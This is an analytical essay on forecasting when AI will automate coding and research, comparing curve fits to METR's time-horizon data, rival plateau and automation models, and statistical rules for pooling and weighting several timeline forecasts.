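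METR staff replied that the main fits left out the oldest models. They expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period since 2019. When the analyst added the older results, the differences between the curves shrank to about three points. No smooth curve fit the change of pace around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 well. A line with a bend there might have fit better, but the analyst did not try one.

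The dispute about 80% horizons was bigger. The analyst distinguished a task of average difficulty for its length from one picked at random. A few very hard tasks pull down the success rate on random tasks, so the 80% horizon for random tasks was about ten times shorter. That tenfold difference moved the linear curve's date for a 125-year horizon by only 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034, which is less than the 31 months between the linear and quadratic dates for 50% horizons.

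A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimates, and said that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. These tasks matter most for deciding whether the curve bends. ErnestScribbler's check found the doubling time robust to errors in human times, but could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If so, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the measured trend would be too slow at the top end.

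### A predicted plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

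The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in units of time rather than in doublings. Missing GPT-2's horizon by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to a curve's error, since that horizon was only seconds long, while a 10% miss on the newest model adds a lot. The S-curve therefore mostly had to match the latest few models. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested each curve on the data they had used to fit it.

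Their S-curve has its inflection point in June 2025. A curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the horizon could never be more than twice its level that month. The record was then around two hours, between o3's 110 minutes in April and GPT-5's 137 minutes in August, which puts the ceiling at around four hours. METR had already measured a longer horizon in December 2025, about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours.

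Ge and colleagues put more emphasis on a second model, in which the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves. One represents the underlying language model and the other the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. The first curve had its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was projected to reach its own on June 6, 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then levels off.

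Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives about 7 hours for July 2026. Both curves would by then have passed half their ceilings, so neither could double again and the horizon could not quadruple. That puts the predicted ceiling below about 27 hours. In May 2026 METR measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and by November the reported horizon of GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, or 40 hours. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update showed some capabilities still improving exponentially. The plateau did not arrive on either schedule. Metavert, which simply extended the recent doubling time, had expected week-long tasks by late 2026.

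The failed dates don't refute the theory behind them, because Ge and colleagues claimed that progress would level off unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They proved that several S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points, can look exponential while new curves keep taking off. In the middle of the process, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have yet to level off. If no new technologies appear, doublings gradually take longer and then stop.

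METR's doubling times have shortened, so either the known technologies had more room to improve than the fit suggested or new ones arrived. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters named the technologies in advance and said when each should level off, because otherwise they can count any year of fast progress as a breakthrough.

### One parameter and 21 years

The AI Futures Model uses a similar ratio in place of r, comparing the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon with the amount needed for the previous doubling. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reported that changing this parameter, one of 33, could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined, and thought that rough estimates of how much AI speeds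 up research would narrow the range more.

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

C is computing power and S is the efficiency of AI software, so CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly f, the share of tasks AI can do, rises from there. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks and 100 times as fast when it can do 99%. Faster research improves S, which raises f again, but each improvement in S is harder to find than the last.

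A simplified calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoints, where f is 37.5% and 1/v is 2.85, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for f to reach 99%. Kwa assumed that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that constant pace, f reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. In the full model, AI speeds up research, but software improvements also become harder to find, and computing power and staff grow more slowly after 2029. The full model's median date is late 2032.

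In the simplified calculation, changing 1/v from one end of its range to the other moves the date from the start of 2029 to the spring of 2034, a spread of about five years. The spread for the parameter in the AI Futures Model is 21 years. However, the two ranges come from different people's judgment, and Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses. The dates are also for different milestones, since an AI that can do 99% of research tasks may still leave some coding to people.

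In Kwa's model, the share of automated tasks follows an S-curve against the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa chose this curve partly because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. It is hard to check against historical data because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact date it gives.

The assumptions in Kwa's model lean towards later dates. Growth in capability can't become superexponential by itself, AI never automates the last few tasks, and those tasks always delay the rest. The median is still in the early 2030s. In Kwa's tests, it moved past 2036 only if automation was slow and software improvements also became hard to find. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A forecaster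 who expects Ge and colleagues' plateau is predicting such a stall, so Kwa's conclusion applies only to curves that keep rising.

### What follows for a forecast with one curve

A single curve is good enough for forecasting the next few months. The three versions of the *AI 2027* rule differ by only half an hour after a year, and a straight line through the recent data gave a good forecast for late 2026. But one curve is not enough for a milestone many doublings away, because the choice of curve can move the date by more than the statistical uncertainty around any single curve.

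A good fit is not enough to choose a curve. In Ge and colleagues' comparison, the single S-curve had less than a tenth of the exponential's error, but METR had already measured a model above its ceiling. In the LessWrong reanalysis, the fits were too close to decide between curves that reach a 125-year horizon in 2029, in 2032 or never. A forecaster who publishes one of those dates has chosen it for other reasons, such as a belief about long tasks or future breakthroughs, and readers need to know those reasons. They also need to know the horizon the forecaster requires, because a forecaster who switches from a superexponential curve to an exponential one may reasonably lower that horizon too and end up with nearly the same date.

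## Rules for pooling several forecasts into one

A forecaster who can't choose between several growth curves can average their distributions, but there is more than one way to do this. Depending on the rule, the combined distribution may be wider or narrower than the individual ones. If two distributions peak at different dates, the combined one may have two peaks, or a single peak at some other date.

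### Three formulas

Let F_i(t) be the probability that member i gives to arrival by date t, and let w_i be that member's weight. The linear pool, or mixture, averages the members' probabilities at each date:

F(t) = Σ w_i F_i(t)

The geometric mean of odds works with p / (1 − p), so a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3. It multiplies the members' odds together, each raised to the power of its weight, and turns the result back into a probability:

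O(t) = Π [F_i(t) / (1 − F_i(t))]^(w_i), and F(t) = O(t) / (1 + O(t))

The quantile average takes a probability and averages the dates. If Q_i(p) is the date by which member i gives a probability p of arrival, then:

Q(p) = Σ w_i Q_i(p)

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, represent each member forecast as a curve of cumulative probability against date. The linear pool averages these curves vertically, and quantile averaging combines them horizontally.

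Suppose two members have equal weight and bell-shaped (normal) distributions. One is centred on the start of 2030 and the other on the start of 2040, and each has a standard deviation of two years. The three rules give very different forecasts:

| Rule | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival in 2034 or 2035 | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.4 years | 2% | Two |
| Quantile average | 2.0 years | 38% | One |
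| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3 years | 61% | One |

Each member gives 2034 and 2035 a combined 2% chance, as does the linear pool. The other two rules make those the most likely years. The geometric mean of odds is even narrower than its members because it is pulled towards whichever of them is more certain. The first member puts the odds that AI has arrived by the start of 2036 at about 740 to 1 in favour, and the second puts them at 43 to 1 against. The first is more certain, so the combined probability is 81%.

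A variant takes the geometric mean of the members' probability densities instead of their cumulative odds. In this example it gives the same distribution as the quantile average.

### Spread within members and between them

For the linear pool, the law of total variance divides the spread into two parts. If member i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and the pool has mean μ, then:

variance of the pool = Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (μ_i − μ)²

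The first sum is the members' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement about the date. In the example these are 4 and 25, so disagreement accounts for 86% of the variance. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, concludes from this formula that diverse members can make the pooled distribution too wide, even though forecasters look for them because their errors cancel out in a point forecast.

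Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread of the quantile average does not depend on how far apart the members' forecasts are. If the second member's forecast moved from 2040 to 2080, the quantile average would move to 2055 and still have a standard deviation of two years.

The same formula applies to the three rising curves in the LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data. With equal weights, and treating each 95% range as roughly normal, the pooled date for a 125-year horizon has a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. Differences between the curves' dates account for about 62% of the variance, so estimating each curve perfectly would remove only the other 38%, unless the dates also moved closer together.

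The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches transformative AI, so its mean date is infinite and the formula no longer works. The linear pool can still include it, and with four equal weights the pooled probability rises to about 75% and stays there. The quantile average has no date to use for this member, and Taylor and Meng note that the method can't be used when part of a member's curve is flat.

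The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on the exact value of a near-zero probability. Suppose three members give a 99% chance of arrival by some date and the fourth gives 1 in 10,000. The combined probability is 76%. If the fourth gives 1 in a million instead, the combined probability falls to 50%, yet few forecasters could justify choosing one of those tiny probabilities over the other. The linear pool gives 74% in both cases.

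### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of transformative or general AI using inputs from 2022 and 2023. The dates are now history, but the review published every member and every weight, so readers can redo the calculation. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models:

- Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors estimate when a training run of the necessary size would become affordable.
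- Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" treat AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and estimate the chance that the next one succeeds.
- The insights-based model extends the historical rate of major discoveries and guesses what share of the necessary ones researchers have already made.
- The whole brain emulation model estimates when a computer could simulate a human brain in detail.
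- The phase-transition model estimates when the economy will next jump to a faster mode of growth, based on earlier jumps.

Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to sum to 1 and averaged them.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
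| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |

Epoch AI combined these with a linear pool and got a median of 2089. Recomputing the pool from the printed figures gives slightly different probabilities:

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
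|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, staff weights | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Geometric mean of odds, staff weights | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 4% | 20% | 44% |
| Linear pool as printed by Epoch AI | 8% | 27% | 54% |

According to the appendix, 29% and 27% differ because Epoch AI pooled fitted curves instead of the printed probabilities. It fitted a gamma distribution to each member's known points, and the curves don't pass exactly through those points. The 2030 column confirms that the printed figures weren't pooled, since the highest is 8%, for biological anchors, and a pool of them could reach 8% only by giving that member all the weight.

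The other five forecasts were judgments, which Epoch AI staff weighted by how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated. The average weights were 0.08 for a survey of 738 AI researchers, 0.23 for the forecasting site Metaculus, 0.40 for the forecasting team Samotsvety, 0.17 for Cotra's personal forecast, and 0.12 for a forecast by the writer Holden Karnofsky. Epoch AI combined these forecasts with the geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2045.

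The 44-year gap between the two medians comes from the individual forecasts in each pool, not from the pooling rules. The judgments had medians between 2039 and 2060, and both rules give them a pooled probability of 57% for 2050. Pooling the models with the geometric rule would still leave their median in the 2090s.

For the models in 2050, the weights mattered more than the choice between these two rules. Switching rules changes the result by five percentage points, while the weights chosen by individual Epoch AI staff members give results from 16% to 41%. Epoch AI had warned, however, that its combined dates were sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology".

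The warning is fairer if the choice includes the median of the members' probabilities, which forecasters sometimes use to limit the influence of outliers. The unweighted median for 2050 is 11%. The staff weights put half the weight on a member that gives 47% and half on members that give 25% or less, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the weighted median between 25% and 47%.

### Why models and judgments might need different rules

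Epoch AI chose the linear pool for combining models because each model starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is true, the overall probability of arrival is the average of the probabilities under each set, weighted by the chance that the set is true. The linear pool calculates this average, using the model weights as the chances. But five weights that sum to 1 leave no probability for all five models being wrong.

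The judgments don't fit this description because each forecaster had already considered several models and other evidence. Epoch AI therefore saw the task as combining the forecasters' information, and used what it considered forecasting best practice.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, argues against using the geometric rule at all. Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. In the post's example, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric rule gives every event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%.

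The same problem affects forecasts of dates. Suppose the three events are arrival before 2030, arrival in the 2030s and arrival later. Pooling the experts' odds for the 2030s gives a probability of 32.5%. Pooling their odds for arrival before 2030 and before 2040, then subtracting the first pooled probability from the second, gives 35%. The linear pool gives one third either way.

One commenter replied with a simulation in which the geometric rule did better. In the simulation, several experts watch the same evidence come in, but each stops at a random moment. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so the geometric rule does better because it favours extreme probabilities. This seems a reasonable description of people forecasting from the same news, but not of growth models, whose extreme probabilities may come from an assumed ceiling or date of infinite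 growth.

### Calibrated members and overconfident ones

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any linear pool (weighted average) of two or more different calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning its probabilities are too cautious. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to whole distributions and showed that the pool is too spread out.

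The proof uses the cumulative probability that each forecast gave up to the date the event happened. For a calibrated forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many events. The pool's value is the weighted average of its members' values. This average varies less than the members' values do, unless they always move together, so the pool's values cluster around 0.5 and too few outcomes fall in its tails.

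Suppose a project's delay is the sum of two independent parts with the same normal distribution. One forecaster knows the first part exactly, the other knows the second, and each gives a calibrated distribution for the total. An equally weighted linear pool of their forecasts has an 80% interval that contains the outcome 96% of the time. The interval is too wide because the pool averages the forecasts instead of combining what the forecasters know, which would give the exact delay.

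A linear pool's extra width can help if its members are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* describes work by Hora showing that the pool can then be better calibrated than its members. Gneiting and Ranjan note that members' distributions are frequently too narrow, which may be why linear pools have often worked well in practice.

In the example with forecasts centred on 2030 and 2040, at least one member will miss the true date, whatever it is, by at least 2.5 standard deviations. Calibrated forecasters would rarely disagree that much, which suggests that at least one of the two is overconfident. The curves fitted to METR's data are probably overconfident too, because each range is calculated assuming that its curve has the right shape. The linear pool's extra spread is a reason to use it for members like these.

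A pool can't correct an error that its members share. *Forecast combinations* warns that if members are overconfident and agree with one another, the pool may stay overconfident. The AI Futures Project combines its uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods with a weighted mixture. Kokotajlo found that all three gave nearly the same answer and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. However, the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and the methods share a model of how effective compute grows, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. One of the group's forecasters lowered the model's probabilities by judgment, which added uncertainty that the mixture could not supply.

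With enough past cases, a statistician can correct the pool's width directly. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes a method that Gneiting and Ranjan proposed, the beta-transformed linear pool:

F(t) = B(Σ w_i F_i(t))

B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters. If both are 1, the pool doesn't change. If both are 2, probabilities move away from 50%, and the 29% recomputed from Epoch AI's table becomes 20%. The parameters have to be estimated from training data. Weather forecasters have plenty of it, but transformative AI has never arrived, so a timeline forecaster would have to guess the parameters. Even with data, the gain may be small. *Forecast combinations* cites case studies by Baran and Lerch that found no substantial difference between the linear pool and more complicated rules.

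### The dispute over averaging quantiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proposed the quantile average as a remedy for pools that are too wide. They proved it has the same mean as the linear pool and a smaller variance. They tested both rules on professional economists' forecasts of American growth and inflation, and the quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow.

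Cooke found the opposite in 49 studies in which experts gave distributions for quantities whose true values the researchers knew. A statistical test of accuracy rejected the quantile average in 28 of the studies, at a threshold that would wrongly reject an accurate method about 5% of the time. The test rejected the equally weighted linear pool in only two, about as many as chance would produce. Taylor and Meng report similarly mixed results for electricity prices. They propose averaging at an angle between horizontal and vertical, and using past data to choose the angle.

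Timeline forecasters have no such data, so *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) is more useful to them. It covers epidemic models, whose projections often depend on scenarios that never happen exactly as described and so can't be compared with outcomes. The paper recommends choosing a rule according to what the disagreement between members means. The linear pool keeps the disagreement because it treats each member as a possible future, while the quantile average removes it because it treats the members as noisy estimates of the same distribution.

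Forecasts from a linear curve and a quadratic curve belong in a linear pool, because the curves are rival accounts of how AI progresses and the truth need not lie halfway between them. The quantile average is easier to defend when several colleagues use the same curve but disagree slightly about its current doubling time.

The quantile average also gives slow members a lot of influence over late dates. For Epoch AI's five models, it puts the median after 2101, compared with 2089 for the published linear pool. The insights-based model has a weight of only 3%, but its median is already past the year 3000, and each extra century in that median would delay the combined median by three years.

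### Members that forecast different events

All three rules assume that the members forecast the same event, but Epoch AI acknowledged that its members did not. Samotsvety's forecasters, for instance, were asked about an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5%, while the brain emulation model was about simulating a brain.

Pooling forecasts of different milestones can make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters agree that Automated Coder has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and TED-AI a 40% chance. If one publishes the first figure and the other publishes the second, a linear pool with equal weights gives 50%, which isn't the probability of either event. The variance formula also counts the gap between the milestones as disagreement between the forecasters.

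When forecasts are for different milestones, a forecaster can convert them to a common one before pooling them. For example, a simulation can turn a forecast for Automated Coder into one for TED-AI by drawing a date from the Automated Coder distribution and adding a randomly drawn waiting time between the two milestones. Adding the median wait to every date would leave out the uncertainty about the wait. Forecasts that make different assumptions about deliberate slowdowns also need converting to a common assumption.

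Models that describe different routes to AI need a different calculation. The biological anchors model gives a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050 through machine learning, and the emulation model gives a 25% chance that brain emulation will be feasible by then. A linear pool of these two, using Epoch AI's relative weights, gives 46%, but a second route can't make arrival less likely. If either route would be enough, the probability is at least 47%, and if the two are also independent, it is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. Epoch AI doubts that they are independent, because success with machine learning would weaken the incentive to develop emulation.

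For alternative routes, the arrival date is the earliest of the members' dates, not an average. If several things are all necessary, it is the latest of their dates. An emulation needs enough computing power, enough funding, a good enough brain scan and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan, so the emulation model simulates a date for each and takes the latest.

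## How the weights are set and revised

In most fields, forecasters weight a model by how accurate its past predictions were. No model of transformative AI has such a record, because the event has never happened. Forecasters therefore choose the weights mainly by judgment and correct them using data on smaller events, such as last year's growth in the time horizon.

### Five ways to choose a weight

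Most timeline forecasters weight each model by how probable they think it is that the model is right or close to right. This method needs no data, but readers can't check the result, and people with the same evidence may choose very different weights, as Epoch AI's staff did.

Equal weights need no data, but they aren't neutral, because they depend on which curves the forecaster includes. With one exponential and one superexponential curve, each gets half the weight. Adding a second superexponential curve of nearly the same shape as the first raises the total weight on superexponential growth to two thirds, without any new evidence about AI.

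When the models have a track record, a forecaster can weight them by past accuracy. One common method makes each weight inversely proportional to the model's mean squared error, so a model whose typical error is twice another's gets a quarter of the other's weight.

Bayesian model averaging starts from credences and revises them using data. If w_i is the old weight of member M_i, and p(D | M_i) is the probability that the member gave to the data D, the new weight is:

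w_i × p(D | M_i) / Σ w_j p(D | M_j)

The formula penalises models that could have fitted almost any data, because they spread their probability over many possible results. This matters for complex models like the AI Futures Model, which Thomas Kwa of METR warned can be more accurate but are also more prone to overfitting and more sensitive to their assumptions.

Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on data not used to fit the models. Suppose one model gives every year an 80% chance of fast progress, another gives every year 20%, and six of the next ten years are fast. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian averaging gives the first model a weight of 94%. If the pattern continues for a century, that model gets nearly all the weight and the combined forecast is about 80%, although only 60% of years are fast. Stacking gives it two thirds of the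 weight, which makes the combined forecast 60%. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) recommend stacking in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* when none of the candidate models is true, as is surely the case for AI growth curves.

| Method | What it needs | Use for a milestone that has never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | A forecaster's judgment | Direct |
| Equal weights | A list of members | Direct |
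| Past accuracy | Each member's earlier forecasts, with outcomes | Only through shorter-range forecasts |
| Bayesian model averaging | Starting weights, and the probability each member gave to the data | Only through related measures, such as the time horizon |
| Stacking | Many outcomes that the members were not fitted to | Only through related measures, and usually with too few outcomes |

The last three methods can give a curve more weight for predicting next year's time horizon well. Using those weights to forecast Automated Coder assumes that a curve that predicts well one year ahead also predicts well ten doublings ahead. The LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data gives reason to doubt this, because its curves predicted existing results about equally well but gave dates years apart. Weights based on those small differences in fit would be mostly noise.

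### Weights chosen by judgment

Cotra's biological anchors report gave its six guesses about training computation these weights:

| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | A brain-sized network that quickly learns whether it did well | 20% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | The same, with a longer wait for feedback | 30% |
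| Neural network, long feedback | The same, with a very long wait | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10% |

Before adjustments, the guesses range from about 10^24 arithmetic operations for the lifetime anchor to about 10^41 for the evolution anchor. The weights add up to only 90%, because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the six would be enough. Few later ensembles have included such a reserve. All six anchors shared one set of assumptions about chip prices, better algorithms and spending, so a mistake in those assumptions would move every date in the same direction, whatever the weights.

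In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra revised the forecast to a median of about 2040. One reason was that she had come to find training with short feedback more plausible. She relied on argument for the revision because no experiment had tested the anchors against each other.

The weights in *AI 2027* were for the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland and Jurkovic chose these:

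| Forecaster | Exponential | Superexponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Jurkovic | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

They took superexponential growth seriously partly because METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, half the long-run figure, though from few data points. They also argued that each doubling needs less new skill as horizons lengthen, but they were less sure this would hold for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

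Lifland later told AXRP that the curve had seemed likely to be superexponential, but that similar weights seemed reasonable because the empirical support was thin and many people disagreed. The two weights of 0.45 therefore partly reflect other people's views, so a reader who averages Lifland's forecast with those people's forecasts counts their views twice.

On the simple curves, only superexponential growth reaches a ten-year horizon before the end of 2028, so the chance of that is 45% under Lifland's weights and 40% under Jurkovic's, a small difference. Lifland made a larger change a month later, replacing a probability of superexponential growth that was the same at every horizon with one that starts lower and rises as horizons lengthen. In the new time-horizon model, growth was superexponential from the start in only 25% of simulations. This change moved the model's median five months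 later. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research, made in the same revision, moved it 13 months, so the structure of the model mattered more than the weights on its curves.

By 2026 Lifland had greatly increased the weight on superexponential growth, to 90%. The new weight isn't directly comparable with the old one because it describes growth against effective compute instead of calendar time, and Lifland expects effective compute to grow more slowly in a few years if AI hasn't taken over much of the research. "Superexponential" also covers very different curves, so the weight tells a reader little without the rate at which doublings shorten. If each doubling took 99% as long as the one before, the *AI 2027* rule would reach a ten-year horizon after 68 months, only five months sooner than an exponential. If each took 90% as long, it would take 37 months.

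*AI 2027* also weighed two complete models against each other. Lifland put "significantly more weight" on the one that starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks, because it separately estimated how long AI would need to master large codebases, vague instructions and other difficulties of real work. The time-horizon model accounted for all these difficulties by raising the required horizon. After the May 2025 revision, the two models' medians were February 2029 and March 2030. Any pair of weights gives a combined median between those dates, so Lifland hardly needed exact weights.

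### The move to coding uplift

The AI Futures Project changed its preferred measure within four months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, the group still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding, so it revised the inputs to that method. Kokotajlo shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

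*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced a weighted mixture of three methods and gave coding uplift the most weight. Each method estimates the effective compute needed for Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Model then projects when companies will have that much.

The revenue method works like the time-horizon method, but extrapolates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the level the forecaster expects when Automated Coder arrives. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is now rising 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and use a current growth rate of five to seven times a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers, neither of which measures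 how well AI writes code.

The AI Futures Model already contains a formula for how much AI speeds up coding at each level of capability, so coding uplift needs no separate threshold. The forecaster enters today's uplift and the time uplift minus 1 takes to double. These two inputs determine how quickly the model automates coding tasks, and therefore when AI alone can cover all of them.

The group preferred uplift because the level that corresponds to Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for revenue or time horizon. Uplift minus 1 should also grow more nearly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute than time horizon does, so forecasters have less need to guess how the curve bends. The group acknowledges that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and a more direct sign of coding ability than revenue.

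Both reasons concern the far end of the extrapolation, but uplift is weak at the near end. Anthropic's staff surveys had uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for an unusually capable model lengthens it to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of respect for researchers who thought it was longer. When Kwa argued for uplift earlier in the year, one commenter doubted that it would make forecasts much narrower, because so little was known about its present value or its trend. For now that seems a fair criticism of the forecasts' precision, but not a reason to reject uplift, because an error of a few months in its doubling time matters less than a disagreement about the shape of the horizon curve that can move the date by two decades.

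### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly identical dates, so the choice of weights made almost no difference. Kokotajlo's view that this agreement also justified slightly more confidence has some merit. The guesses could have contradicted one another, and Kokotajlo entered them without working out the resulting dates. The group also did not pick the methods after seeing which ones agreed. Months earlier, in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its members had already named uplift studies and revenue as possible alternatives to METR's trend.

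The methods share a projection of effective compute, one person's inputs and an estimate of present uplift. The outside data also overlap, since revenue is linked to uplift when companies pay for coding agents that speed up their engineers. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set the uplift inputs.

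Statisticians measure this kind of overlap by the correlation ρ between the members' errors. If n members are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Here σ is the typical error of one member. If three methods each have a typical error of two years and their errors are unrelated, the error of the average is about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.9 years, hardly better than using one method. Three methods this correlated are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent ones.

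Agreement is also less surprising when methods share their mistakes. As an invented example, suppose Kokotajlo gives the shared model a 60% chance of being roughly right, and the three methods would agree 80% of the time if it is. If independent methods would agree only 10% of the time when the model is wrong, seeing them agree raises the probability that it is roughly right from 60% to 92%. But methods with the same inputs might agree 70% of the time even when the model is wrong, in which case the probability rises only to 63%. The justified gain in confidence therefore depends heavily on how often the methods would agree when the model is wrong.

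Different people running the same model agreed much less than one person running three methods did. These were the three forecasters' dates for Automated Coder in August 2026, including each one's final adjustments by judgment:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
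| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are more than two years apart and the 90% dates are forty years apart. Comparing the forecasters gives a better estimate of the uncertainty than comparing the methods, though the forecasters are not independent either, since Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland on the doubling time for uplift. One reader proposed using short-term forecasts to judge whom to trust, which amounts to weighting forecasters by past accuracy. This would require them to make many short-term predictions that differ enough to show who is more accurate.

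Kokotajlo found that a further check, described in AI Futures Project posts, also agreed. The group compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's speed, and stretched the remaining dates to match. The scenario takes 1.75 years, from April 2025 to the start of 2027, to reach an Automated Coder. At 75% speed this would take 1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years, which moves the date to mid-2027. At 60% the date would be early 2028. This check uses real outcomes, which the other methods mostly do not. But it relies on the scenario for the distance between today's AI and an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo was the scenario's lead author.

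Three months later the shared part of the model failed. All three methods rely on it for how quickly AI speeds up AI research, and it had made the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November very unlikely. If the inference is right, agreement among the August methods had given no protection against the error. In November the group used a new set of methods to forecast its Superhuman AI Researcher:

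| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |

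The dates again agree closely, but the methods again overlap, since several use METR's report on Anthropic or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if Anthropic is unusual, several dates are wrong for the same reason.

### Revising the weights after one year and after two

Lifland's 2025 weights can show how much a forecaster should learn from new data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the exponential curve predicts 2.7 doublings of the time horizon after 12 months, the superexponential curve 2.9 and the subexponential curve 2.5. After 24 months, they predict 5.3, 7.2 and 4.5 doublings respectively.

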